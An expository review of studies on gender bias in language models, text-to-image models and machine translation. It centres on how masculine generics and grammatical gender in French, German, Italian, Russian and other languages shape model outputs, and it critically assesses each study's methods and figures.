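In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) studied how often models use masculine generics when they answer everyday French requests. A program that counts these forms must first recognize nouns for people, then exclude masculine nouns that refer to a particular man. The researchers compiled a database of 16,652 French nouns for people from dictionaries and other word lists. They sorted the requests using the 5,140 nouns that are only masculine.

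The requests came from four existing collections of instructions and answers. People wrote two of them, a set of questions and answers by French Wikipedia users and a set of conversations from the Open Assistant project. Models wrote or translated the other two. Doyen and Todirascu removed requests that seemed to be about a particular person, such as those with a name, the question word *qui* ("who"), or a role noun after *mon* ("my"). This left 4,556 requests with masculine generics and many more without, of which they took 10,000.

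The researchers sent these requests to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. Many French words for people have other meanings (*facteur* can mean "postman" or "factor"), so the researchers used GPT-4o mini to check whether each noun referred to a person in context. Its answers closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 2,013 nouns.

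On average, 27.57% of the answers contained a masculine generic when the request had none, and 78.55% did when the request had one. The first figure is low mainly because many answers don't mention people. When Doyen and Todirascu counted only answers that mention people, the rate rose to between 69% and 76%, which implies that somewhat fewer than 40% of the answers mention people. French speakers who ask about people will therefore see masculine generics in far more than 28% of answers, even if they don't use any themselves.

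The researchers also calculated what share of all nouns for people were masculine generics, and compared it with the shares of neutral nouns, such as *personne*, and inclusive forms, such as *il ou elle* ("he or she").

| Who wrote the answers | Masculine generics in the request | Masculine generics | Neutral nouns | Inclusive forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | No | 54–59% | 15–18% | 0.1–0.8% |
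| Six models | Yes | 77–80% | 5–9% | 0.1–0.8% |
| People (Open Assistant) | No | 65% | 19% | 0.75% |
| People (Wikipedia) | No | 61% | 15% | 0.35% |

By this measure, people used slightly more masculine generics than the models did. The Open Assistant writers used at least one masculine generic in a significantly smaller share of their answers than any model did, while the Wikipedia writers were roughly level with the models. Longer answers have more chances to include such a noun, and some topics involve more people, so a difference in these shares doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in wording habits. Among answers that mention people, the rates for models and human writers were too close to tell apart. The human comparison is also narrow, since only 311 Open Assistant pairs remained after filtering.

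Models and human writers also rarely used inclusive forms. Llama 3 8B used them most, adding endings in brackets, as in *vendeur(euse)* ("salesman/saleswoman"), but it sometimes formed them incorrectly or used them for nouns that don't refer to people. No model used gender-neutral pronouns such as *iel* except to explain them.

The rise from 28% to 79% is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the requests in the two groups were different. A masculine generic refers to people, so the answer to a request that contains one is more likely to mention people too. The table partly avoids this problem by counting nouns instead of answers, and its figures rise from 54–59% to 77–80%. The topics may still differ. A question about how a company should treat its *employés* will probably be answered using that word, while a question about a city may lead to *habitants* ("inhabitants") or to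 no people at all. Only minimal pairs could isolate the effect of the wording.

Doyen and Todirascu call an answer biased if it contains a masculine generic. They base this on the experiments in which readers took such nouns to refer to men, so their definition concerns the answer's effect on readers. The results don't show that the models treated the people as men, and the researchers tried to exclude every case in which a masculine noun referred to a particular man. Someone who considers the masculine neutral could regard the same answers as standard French.

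### When a model has to invent a person

A story or character sketch is better evidence of a male reading, because the model has to decide who the person is. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues used German prompts to ask eight models to describe a fictional person. Some prompts used the grammatically feminine *die Person* and others the grammatically masculine *der Mensch* ("the human"), though both nouns can refer to a person of any gender.

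The invented person's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender in 53% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. If half the prompts used each noun, a model unaffected by grammar would match about 50% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku came close to that, at 53%, because it wrote about women 93% of the time whichever noun the prompt used. GPT-4o mini matched the noun in 80% of cases and wrote about women 64% of the time. If its prompts were evenly split, it described a woman about 94% of the time after *die Person* and 34% after *der Mensch*.

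This is consistent with the models inferring a person's gender from grammatical agreement. After *die Person*, the next pronoun is *sie*, which can easily lead a model to make the character a woman. The evidence isn't conclusive, since *Person* and *Mensch* may appear in different kinds of text. The classification of the answers could also have exaggerated the effect. One of the two methods counted gendered words, and if these included pronouns, it could have treated a *sie* that merely agrees with *die Person* as a reference to a woman. Gnadt and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting a gender only when a second method, based on a language model, gave the same result. In a manual check of 240 texts, the result was correct 95% of the time.

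The two nouns are also not masculine generics. In another set of prompts, the researchers used masculine occupation nouns but specified a particular fictional person, because a model could otherwise have read the nouns generically. Their results show that grammatical gender can influence whom a model invents, but they don't show how often a model interprets an ordinary *Arzt* as a man.

*Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) examines requests that contain no masculine noun for the model to copy. Its anonymous authors used English instructions to have GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini write 4,050 workplace dialogues in French, German and Russian. In one scenario, a manager wants to promote "my best" carpenter, nurse or accountant and refers to the employee as "they". The model had to invent a name for the employee. The study covered 30 occupations,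 some mostly male, some mostly female and some balanced.

A program counted the masculine and feminine words, and about 60% of them were masculine. The ranges below cover the three scenarios: a promotion, an introduction to a mentor and an award for good performance.

| Model | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66–76% | 58–61% | 65–78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56–63% | 56–61% | 52–58% |
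| o4-mini | 58–60% | 57–61% | 53–63% |

The paper uses these percentages to measure the gender the model chose for the employee, on the grounds that nearly all gendered words in a dialogue refer to that person. This is doubtful because the program counted articles and adjective endings, which in French and German agree with every noun, including words for things such as a project or a team. The dialogues also include a manager or a new colleague, who can be male or female. The German figures hardly differ between models or scenarios, so they may partly reflect the normal mix of masculine and feminine words in German.

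In the second part of the study, GPT-4o read 810 of the dialogues and judged who appeared to have expertise. It named a woman in 65% of the German dialogues, 58% of the French and 54% of the Russian. In the French dialogues, men held authority more often than women, at 38% against 29%. The authors compare this to workplaces that recognize women's competence without promoting them. But the employee under discussion is probably the expert in most of these conversations, so the judge's answers suggest that many of the employees were women, even though most of the gendered words were masculine.

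The word counts therefore don't show that the models made most of the employees male. Counting the names given to the employees would have tested this more directly. The scenarios also differed in how open they were, since the mentor scenario offered the model "[He/She]" instead of "they". All three told the model to "be inclusive". The study appeared at MELT, a workshop on multilingual language technology held alongside a 2025 conference on language models. The MELT Workshop's *Call for Participation* (2025) describes all submissions as non-archival, so this version may be the only one.

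### Newer models and the missing naming task

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the French or German tests on 2026 models. The rate of masculine forms may not have changed much, because a model that answers in standard French will use masculine generics unless its developer or the user asks for something else. The gender of invented people is harder to predict, since the share of women ranged from 28% to 93% across models of roughly the same generation in Gnadt and colleagues' German tests.

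*BiasLab* (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on a different question: whether men or women make better managers. All ten slightly favored women, mainly because they rejected claims of male superiority more strongly than they endorsed claims of female superiority. This doesn't settle how newer models treat masculine nouns, because a model that favors women when asked directly can still write *der Manager* and *er* throughout a German answer.

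There also seems to be no published study that gives language models the task in which German speakers named famous people. The closest is *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024), which asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the winners of acting awards. Just under half the names they gave were male, but the questions specified a gender, as in "Best Actress", and had correct answers. GPT-3.5 still occasionally got the gender wrong, naming Fredric March as the Best Actress of 1932. To replicate the human experiment, researchers could repeatedly ask a model to name any three politicians, changing only the form of the noun. The answers would be real people of known gender, so researchers could count the women without having to interpret masculine words.

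## Pictures of people whose gender was not given

A German answer about *einen guten Arzt* can use *er* throughout and still mean any doctor. A picture can't leave gender open as easily, because a model asked for a photo of an accountant's face has to produce a particular face, which nearly always looks like a man's or a woman's. Pictures also avoid a problem with counting masculine words in text, which is that German grammar may require those words even when the answer means a person of any gender.

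### From the prompt to the face

Most of the image models discussed here work in two stages. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. A second network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the embedding, until a picture remains. Running two prompts from the same starting noise shows how the change in wording affects the picture. When Friedrich and colleagues compared English "doctor" and German *Doktor* this way, they got two portraits that were almost identical except for the doctor's apparent gender.

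The embedding can favor one gender before the model draws anything. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) measured this in CLIP, a widely used encoder, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. "Doctor" scored 0.962 with "male doctor" and 0.947 with "female doctor", while "nurse" scored 0.951 with "male nurse" and 0.973 with "female nurse". These small differences matter. *LightFair* (2025) compared the embeddings of 80 occupations with pictures of men and women, and found that the more an embedding leaned toward one gender, the more lopsided Stable Diffusion's pictures were. It also examined six occupations more closely and found that the second network amplified the lean.

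Those measurements used English prompts. A masculine noun such as *Buchhalter* ("accountant") could increase the bias toward men if the encoder learned the word mostly from captions of pictures of men.

Many newer systems also have a language model interpret the prompt, following built-in instructions that the user doesn't see. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) turned the internal representations of neutral English prompts back into words and often found gendered terms that weren't in the prompts. Removing the built-in instructions made these terms much rarer.

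In some commercial systems, the German noun may never reach the image model. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English. The gender of *Buchhalter* then affects the picture only if the English prompt preserves it.

### MAGBIG: 150 occupations in nine languages

Friedrich and colleagues created a set of prompts called MAGBIG to compare image models across languages. It covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, as in "an ambitious person". Five of its languages have gendered nouns for people (Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish), and four do not (Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean). The researchers translated the English prompts by machine, and native speakers checked every translation and corrected about 10%.

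The occupation prompts ask for a photo of someone's face, in up to four wordings.

| Wording | German for "of an accountant" | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noun (masculine generic where nouns have gender) | *eines Buchhalters* | All nine |
| Feminine | *einer Buchhalterin* | The five with gendered nouns |
| Starred | *eine\*r Buchhalter\*in* | German |
| Indirect | *einer Person, die Finanzen für andere als Beruf verwaltet* ("of a person who manages finances for others as a profession") | All nine |

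The researchers tested five models: MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina 2. They generated 100 portraits per prompt, more than 1.8 million in total, and used a program called FairFace to classify each face as male or female. They then calculated the mean absolute deviation, or MAD, from an even split:

MAD = (|p₁ − 0.5| + |p₂ − 0.5| + … + |pₙ − 0.5|) / n

Here *n* is the number of prompts and each *p* is the share of women in the pictures for one prompt. Suppose women make up 10% of the accountants a model draws, 90% of the nurses and 40% of the teachers. The deviations are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so the MAD is 0.3. The score can range from 0 to 0.5, which it reaches when every occupation is drawn as all male or all female.

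A model that chose gender by coin flip would rarely draw exactly 50 women in 100 pictures, so the researchers simulated a random baseline, which deviates from an even split by about 0.08. This baseline is lenient, because 100 real coin flips would deviate by only about 0.04 on average.

All five models were clearly more lopsided than this baseline, although AltDiffusion was less so than the others for occupations. The scores had no clear link to grammatical gender. MultiFusion was much more lopsided in Spanish than in French, though both languages use masculine generics, and models also scored high in languages without gendered nouns.

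A low score can be misleading. AltDiffusion doesn't officially support German, and MultiFusion doesn't officially support Arabic or Japanese. In these languages, their scores were close to the baseline, but the pictures often had little to do with the prompt.

The MAD also can't show whether a masculine noun makes a model draw more men, because a surplus of men and an equal surplus of women give the same score. If a masculine word for "nurse" reduced the share of women from 90% to 60%, the deviation would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, so a large effect of grammar would appear as an improvement. Finding no link between MAD and grammar is therefore weak evidence that masculine nouns have no effect.

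Friedrich and colleagues checked whether MultiFusion and AltDiffusion produced more images of men or of women. In most languages, men were the majority in the images for more than half of the occupations, with both ordinary and indirect wording, but the average lean toward men was usually small.

Klassert and colleagues used MAGBIG's German and English prompts, with some additions, to test five other models. With the ordinary noun, more than 80% of the faces from Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were male in German. In English the figure was about 70% for Playground and lower for the other models. Yet the MAD for gender did not differ significantly between the two languages. Across all models and wordings, women made up 72% of faces for health care and social services in English and 59% in German. In construction and maintenance, their share was higher in German (30%) than in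 English (14%), although masculine nouns should lower it. If the German average included the prompts with feminine nouns, that could explain the increase.

### What changing the words did

When the prompt used a feminine noun, the models tested in MAGBIG drew almost only women, even for occupations they otherwise showed as male. So they could draw a female firefighter, but didn't by default.

The starred form gave a slightly lower MAD than either the masculine or the indirect wording. But it mainly changed faces from male to female, and it left more occupations with a female majority than with a male one. Friedrich and colleagues explain this by how the words are split into tokens. One encoder splits *Jurist\*in* ("lawyer") into the same stem and suffix *-in* as the feminine *Juristin*, with the star as an extra token between them, and the star itself seems to have little effect.

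The researchers' spelling probably strengthened this effect. They wrote "a doctor" as *eine\*r Ärzt\*in*, with the umlaut of the feminine *Ärztin*. Without the stars, this is exactly the feminine phrase *einer Ärztin*. A form such as *Arzt\*Ärztin* would have kept the masculine word intact and might have produced more pictures of men.

Indirect wording usually lowered the MAD too, but never to the baseline. The reduction was not significant for MultiFusion in English or Spanish, or for AltDiffusion in Chinese. Removing the masculine noun can't fully explain the reduction, because AltDiffusion's MAD also fell in Korean and Japanese, where the ordinary noun has no masculine ending. Describing the work instead of naming the job may weaken the stereotype in any language. In German, the indirect prompt also contains the grammatically feminine *Person*, which could have increased the number of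 women by itself.

The indirect prompts made it harder to get the requested portrait. To produce 100 pictures with a visible face, MultiFusion typically needed 122 attempts instead of 109, MuLan 118 instead of 105, and CogView4 106 instead of 100. The pictures also matched the occupation slightly less well, partly because they tended to show people at work in a detailed setting rather than a close-up of a face. Someone who wants an illustration of the job rather than a portrait might not mind this.

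### Masculine and paired nouns for groups

A smaller experiment tests the effect of German masculine nouns more directly. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 for pictures of groups of people in 50 science and technology occupations and 20 in education and social work. They worded the prompt for each occupation in three ways: in German with the masculine noun (*von Geologen*, "of geologists"), in German with both the masculine and feminine nouns (*von Geologen und Geologinnen*), and in English. The three researchers counted the men and women in the pictures themselves, and their counts agreed closely.

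| Share of women | Masculine | Paired | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, science and technology | 28% | 37% | 28% |
| FLUX.1, science and technology | 17% | 47% | 26% |
| DALL-E 3, education and social work | 47% | 46% | 53% |
| FLUX.1, education and social work | 40% | 69% | 64% |

FLUX.1 drew far more women after the paired form in both fields. In education and social work, the masculine noun turned a female majority into a male one, much as it overrode female stereotypes in the continuation task with human readers. For DALL-E 3, the masculine and English prompts gave nearly the same result in science and technology, as expected if the system translated *Geologen* as "geologists". The paired form still made a difference there, so the rewritten prompt must have kept some of its meaning.

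The difference between masculine and paired nouns occurs within a single language, but without a neutral German wording for comparison, it doesn't show how much the masculine itself contributed. Böckling and colleagues also generated only one picture per prompt. They counted every person separately in their significance tests, although DALL-E 3 drew about nine people in each science and technology picture, and the genders of people in the same picture presumably weren't independent. The tests therefore overstate the certainty of the results, particularly for the smaller differences in DALL-E 3.

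### GRAMVIS: nouns whose gender contradicts the stereotype

Most masculine job titles describe people of either gender, so when a model draws a man, it is hard to tell whether grammar or stereotype is the cause. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by using nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype. French *une sentinelle* ("a guard") is feminine, although people tend to imagine a guard as a man. German *der Wildfang* ("tomboy") is masculine.

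Their data set, GRAMVIS, has 40 such nouns in each of five languages: French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. The researchers translated every noun into English and Chinese for comparison. They put each version into four sentence templates and had DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro draw four pictures per prompt, for a total of 28,800. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, classified each person as male, female or neither, and at least two had to agree.

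For masculine nouns, 73% of the people pictured were men, compared with 22% for the English translations. For feminine nouns, the paper's summary reports 38% women, compared with 28% in English. But the English figures in its detailed results average about 35%, so the increase is about 3 percentage points, which is the figure Saeed and colleagues use in their analysis. The averages below, calculated from the detailed results, show how much the models differed.

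| Model | Men, masculine nouns: English → gendered language | Women, feminine nouns: English → gendered language |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 14% → 82% | 22% → 36% |
| Ideogram v3 | 14% → 68% | 32% → 42% |
| DALL-E 3 | 40% → 71% | 49% → 35% |

The increase in men after masculine nouns was significant for all 15 combinations of model and language compared with English, and for 13 compared with Chinese. But several features of the design make it doubtful that grammatical gender caused the whole increase.

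The templates repeat the noun's gender in other words of the sentence. One French template begins with *une seule* and *engagée* for feminine nouns but *un seul* and *engagé* for masculine ones. In German, the person concentrates on *ihre Aufgabe* ("her task") or *seine Aufgabe* ("his task"), while the English version has "their task". These forms are grammatically correct, and real users would write them too. But the experiment measured the effect of the whole gendered sentence, and *seine* could suggest a man even if the noun had no influence.

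Many of the nouns don't name a person. The masculine lists include the Spanish words for perfume and ballet, the Italian word for embroidery and the Russian word for a squeal, while the feminine lists include words for computer science, the air force and logic. *Un commérage*, one of the paper's main examples, is a piece of gossip, but an English "gossip" can also be a person who gossips. So the English prompt may describe a type of person often imagined as a woman, and the French one a person who represents a piece of gossip.

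Other English translations specify a woman. *Un laideron* is an ugly woman, and *der Backfisch* is an old word for a teenage girl. The low share of men in English for these words reflects the prompt's meaning, so it isn't a neutral baseline. *Backfisch* also means fried fish. If a model's training didn't cover the older sense, its output would depend mostly on the masculine grammar and the model's default depiction of a person. More men would then appear partly because the model misinterpreted the word.

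Some of the genders are wrong. *Sage-femme* ("midwife") and *starlette* are feminine in French but are listed as *un sage-femme* and *un starlette*, and the neuter German *Luder* has a masculine article. These errors affect only a few nouns, but the list has just 40 per language.

Saeed and colleagues found that, for masculine nouns, the effect generally persisted within categories such as occupations and personal traits. The mix of topics is therefore less likely to explain the result, but only about 15 of the 89 masculine nouns are occupations, or about three per language. Comparing nouns within a category also can't correct for poor translations.

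The most surprising results came from DALL-E 3, which drew fewer women for feminine nouns in German and Russian than in English. Women made up 53% of people in English but 25% in German, and 50% in English but 26% in Russian. Two possible explanations do not assume that feminine grammar makes a model draw men. Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers have worked harder to balance pictures for English prompts. This fits the nearly even English figures, since the nouns have male stereotypes and Flux drew mostly men for them. DALL-E 3's translation of German prompts may also explain the German result, because even two English wordings of the same request can give different pictures.

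The measured effect also depends on the comparison language. Feminine nouns increased the share of women by about 3 points relative to English but by 18 relative to Chinese. Neither language has gendered nouns, so grammar can't explain the difference between these results. GRAMVIS has no minimal pairs to avoid this problem, because Saeed and colleagues deliberately chose nouns without a counterpart of the other gender. The gaps it found between languages are consistent with an effect of masculine grammar, but the 51-point increase is not a reliable estimate of the size of that effect.

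### Classifying faces automatically

A generated person has no gender apart from what the picture shows. A classifier can estimate how often viewers would see a man or a woman, but not how the image model represented the person internally. Estimates from the FairFace classifier seem fairly good. Friedrich and colleagues compared its labels with human judgments of 250 generated people and found 93.2% agreement. On about 2,000 photographs of real people, FairFace matched their self-reported gender 97.3% of the time.

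Random errors at this rate would usually make a model look more balanced than it is. If a classifier mistook 7% of women for men and 7% of men for women, a set with 90% women would appear to have 84%. Errors linked to occupation are a bigger problem. A classifier that tends to label people in hard hats as men would overcount men among construction workers in every language. This matters less when comparing two wordings for the same job, unless the wording also changes the clothes or the setting.

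FairFace also has only two gender categories, so it can't show whether neutral wording leads to more androgynous faces. GRAMVIS allowed a "neither" label, which the classifiers gave to 5.1% of pictures from prompts in gendered languages and 0.4% from English ones. The difference could come from more ambiguous faces or, because some prompts were about perfume or a squeal, from pictures without a clear person. The percentages of men and women leave these pictures out, although including them barely changed the results.

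### Image models in 2026

Newer image models still have strong gender defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave four English prompts to two models available that January. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 71% of 1,600 pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women in 94%. GPT Image 1.5's results depended strongly on the wording, with men drawn 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 28% for "someone". No published test seems to have compared masculine and gender-fair nouns in the models released in 2026.

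That 71-point difference is larger than the average effect of masculine nouns in GRAMVIS, and it arose within one language, with no change in grammatical gender. Translating a prompt replaces every word, so a large gap between German and English could also come from the change in wording. A later paper, *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), which included GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, covered social bias in general and found more biased pictures for Korean prompts than for English ones, though Korean has no grammatical gender.

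Stating the gender doesn't always override the default either. When Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation" in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, it drew a man in every picture they sampled. They also tested 1,831 scenes chosen because the model tended to draw a stereotype when the prompt left a detail such as gender, race or profession open. Where all three pictures from the open prompt showed the stereotype, explicit requests for it succeeded 97% of the time, but requests for the opposite succeeded only 54%. MAGBIG's feminine nouns worked much more reliably, but they appeared in portrait prompts for ordinary occupations, not in scenes selected for a stereotyped default.

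## Translating into a language that requires a gender

An English product review that says "I was disappointed" doesn't show whether a man or a woman wrote it. A Russian translation usually does, because the verb and the adjective both take a masculine or feminine ending. The same happens in Italian with "the doctor arrived", which becomes *il dottore è arrivato* or *la dottoressa è arrivata*. A model writing a story can give an invented person any gender, but a translation is supposed to match its original, and any gender the original lacks is the translator's addition.

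### Five ways to translate "I was disappointed"

The Russian wordings below follow examples from Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner (2025), in *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*.

| Output | Russian | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *ja byl razočarovan* | Wrong if a woman wrote the review |
| Feminine | *ja byla razočarovana* | Wrong if a man wrote it |
| Both | *ja byl(a) razočarovan(a)* | Clumsy in a long text, and covers only two genders |
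| Neutral rewording | *menja razočarovalo* ("it disappointed me") | Rarely possible throughout a text |
| Question to the user | "Did a man or a woman write this?" | The user may not know |

Neutral rewording works for this sentence, but most past-tense verbs in a review, such as "I bought", also need a gendered ending. According to Popović and colleagues, a translator can rarely avoid all of these endings without mistakes or awkward phrasing.

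A system can also show two complete translations. Google Translate used to translate the Turkish sentence for "he/she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" and the one for "he/she is a nurse" as "she is a nurse". In 2018 Google began to show both versions when translating sentences from Turkish into English, and single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. According to Google's help page *Get gendered translations*, the feature is available in fewer languages for short sentences than for single words.

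A sentence about one person of unknown gender needs two translations, but "The secretary was angry with the boss" needs four, and a sentence with *n* such people needs 2ⁿ. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) proposes a single translation with a masculine and a feminine option wherever the gender matters. The system links each option to a person in the original, so choosing a female secretary changes every word that depends on her gender.

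Often, though, a system returns only one translation, and its default decides the gender.

### Prior Bias and ignored context

A masculine translation can have two causes. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the pronoun shows that the librarian is a woman, so a system that writes *il bibliotecario* (masculine) has failed to use that information. If the sentence had "they" instead of "she", the same translation would show only which gender the system defaults to when the sentence doesn't specify one.

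*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately for translation from English into Italian. It used WinoMT, a set of 3,888 sentences that each contain an occupation and a pronoun revealing the person's gender. The usual score is the share of occupations translated with the right gender, so a system that made everyone masculine would still be right whenever the pronoun was "he". Minimal pair accuracy counts a pair of sentences only if the system gets both the "he" and the "she" version right, so that system would score zero.

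To measure the default itself, the researchers replaced the pronouns with "they" and calculated what they call Prior Bias:

Masculine Prior Bias = M / (M + F)

*M* is the number of sentences in which a program detected a masculine form for the occupation, and *F* is the number in which it detected a feminine form. No answer is correct or incorrect, and a system that used both forms equally often would score 50%. The formula leaves out sentences in which the program found no gender, so a system gets no credit for neutral wording.

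The researchers compared three versions of one model with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 is a general model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on monolingual and translated texts. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of translation-related tasks.

| Model | Correct when "he" | Correct when "she" | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine Prior Bias |
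|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Instruction tuning reduced the masculine Prior Bias by about 10 percentage points and tripled minimal pair accuracy, while extra training on texts improved neither. TowerInstruct still used the masculine three times out of four when the gender was unspecified, and it got fewer of the "he" sentences right than TowerBase did.

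Attention weights indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. In one of the most responsive parts of the network, the weight on "she" or "her" rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct, so most of the increase came before the translations improved. Manna and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning taught the model to use a signal it had already learned to find. Attention weights can't prove this, since they show only a correlation. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) has since presented causal evidence that attention heads encode gender, using Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models and four target languages.

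The evidence that instruction tuning helps comes from one model family and one language pair, and Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the tuning helped. Llama 2 is also small and old by 2026 standards, but larger models can make the same kind of mistake. In September 2025, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante* in a sentence with "he", and "farmer" as the masculine *il contadino* in one with "she".

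### Ambiguous people in Italian, Dutch and Basque translations

WinoMT sentences are deliberately tricky because they mention two people and often pair an occupation with the less expected pronoun. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) uses more natural English sentences from an existing translation data set. A linguist marked each person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked the gendered words for that person in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART, an older translation model.

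| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Known gender, translated correctly | 277 | 253 |
| Feminine → masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine → feminine | 0 | 2 |

A translation system can use context well and still have a strong masculine default. When the English left a person's gender ambiguous, TowerInstruct used the masculine in Italian 86% of the time, and mBART 88%. But when the English specified a gender and the Italian showed one, TowerInstruct got it wrong only 8 times in 285.

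Italian translations don't always have to mark a person's gender. For almost 490 people, including some whose gender was known, the linguist found no matching gendered word, largely because Italian usually omits subject pronouns. The systems also sometimes used both genders for the same person. In translating "you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct described the same "you" with the feminine *asciutta* ("dry") and the masculine *bravo* ("nice").

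Translation systems assign a gender less often when the target language requires fewer gender choices. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, had DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM translate 480 sentences such as "The assistant finished the work" into Spanish, Greek, German and Dutch. On average, the worker was masculine in 74% of the Spanish translations, 72% of the Greek and 67% of the German. In Dutch, each system wrote mostly neutral translations, because most Dutch role nouns can refer to someone of any gender.

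In the other three languages, feminine translations were largely limited to occupations held mostly by women in the United States. For occupations with a male majority or a balanced workforce, 87% to 93% of translations were masculine. If stereotypes alone had determined the gender, translations for the balanced occupations should have been split more evenly between masculine and feminine.

The problem also arises when the original isn't in English. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which doesn't mark gender on most words for people. Every system favored masculine forms for occupations in the gendered target languages, more than real differences between occupations would justify.

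### Whether systems switch to neutral wording

A system might use the masculine because it can't find a natural neutral wording. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, reduced this problem by testing adjectives, which often have neutral synonyms. For example, a system translating "fit" into Spanish can use *fuerte* ("strong"), which is the same for women and men, or *en forma* ("in shape").

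The researchers collected translations into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic from 21 systems, though not every system covered all three languages. They compared sentences such as "'I think I'm talented', she said" with versions in which the speaker was "I" throughout. If *N* is the share of neutral translations, the change they looked for is:

ΔN = N(gender unknown) − N(gender known)

ΔN is positive if a system uses neutral wording more often when the text leaves a person's gender open. When the ambiguity came from "I" or "you", ΔN stayed within 3 percentage points of zero, so no system clearly adjusted its wording. About 39% of Spanish translations and 19% of Czech and Icelandic ones were neutral even when the text gave the person's gender.

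Masculine forms usually became more common instead. In Spanish, GPT-4's share of masculine translations rose from 33% to 56%, while its feminine share fell from 29% to 6%. But the masculine share fell in 9 of the 46 combinations of system and language, including GPT-4 in Icelandic.

Five of the 46 combinations became more neutral with "they", which can be a deliberate way to avoid gender. The largest change was in Claude 3.5's Icelandic translations, where the neutral share rose from 22% to 40%, mostly because the model added a second ending to the adjective. Three systems became more neutral in Czech, mainly by choosing adjectives with a single form, and none became more neutral in Spanish.

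Stereotypes affected the choice between masculine and feminine but not the share of neutral translations. Claude 3.5 used the masculine in 78% of its Czech translations when the speaker's manner was described with a stereotypically male adverb, such as "debonairly", and in 48% when the adverb was stereotypically female, such as "demurely". The neutral shares were 16% and 17%, respectively. Dawkins and colleagues infer that systems choose the adjective first and its gender second, which would explain why they rarely choose a different adjective when the gender is unspecified.

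Adding "their" to an English sentence can make its translation less gender-neutral. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues changed "finished the work" to "finished their work", DeepL's neutral Dutch translations fell from a majority to 7%, often because it translated "their" as *zijn* ("his"). GPT-4o still wrote neutral Dutch 70% of the time. In German, Google Translate and DeepL sometimes translated a single firefighter as several.

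Even explicit instructions don't reliably produce neutral translations. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight models to label English sentences from the European Parliament as gendered or neutral, then translate them accordingly into Italian, Spanish, German or Greek. The models usually recognized when the English left gender open, but they often wrote gendered translations of sentences they had labelled neutral. A neutral Italian translation of "pensioners", for example, is *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people") instead of the masculine *i pensionati*.

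Neutral translation is difficult partly because it rarely has one standard wording, while a masculine translation is much more predictable. For each language, three professional translators neutralized the same sentences, and all three chose the same wording only 9% to 15% of the time.

### Product reviews by human and machine translators

People who translate such sentences face the same choice. *Gender and bias in Amazon review translations* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2024) compares Croatian and Russian translations of 196 English reviews. The translations came from professional translators, students, conventional translation systems and GPT-3.5. Only two of the original reviews indicated the writer's gender, in both cases female. The translators had no instructions about gender, and GPT-3.5 was told only to translate.

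About two-thirds of the translations marked the writer's gender, and every group used the masculine more often than the feminine. The professionals made 41% of all the Croatian reviews masculine and 30% feminine. For the Russian reviews, the figures were 45% and 18%. Most of the translators were women, and the women also chose the masculine more often, so the translators weren't simply using their own gender.

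The machines used the masculine more often than the human translators did. GPT-3.5 used the feminine in only 0.5% of the Russian reviews that showed a gender. In Croatian, it often wrote both the masculine and feminine endings, which only one of the human translators did.

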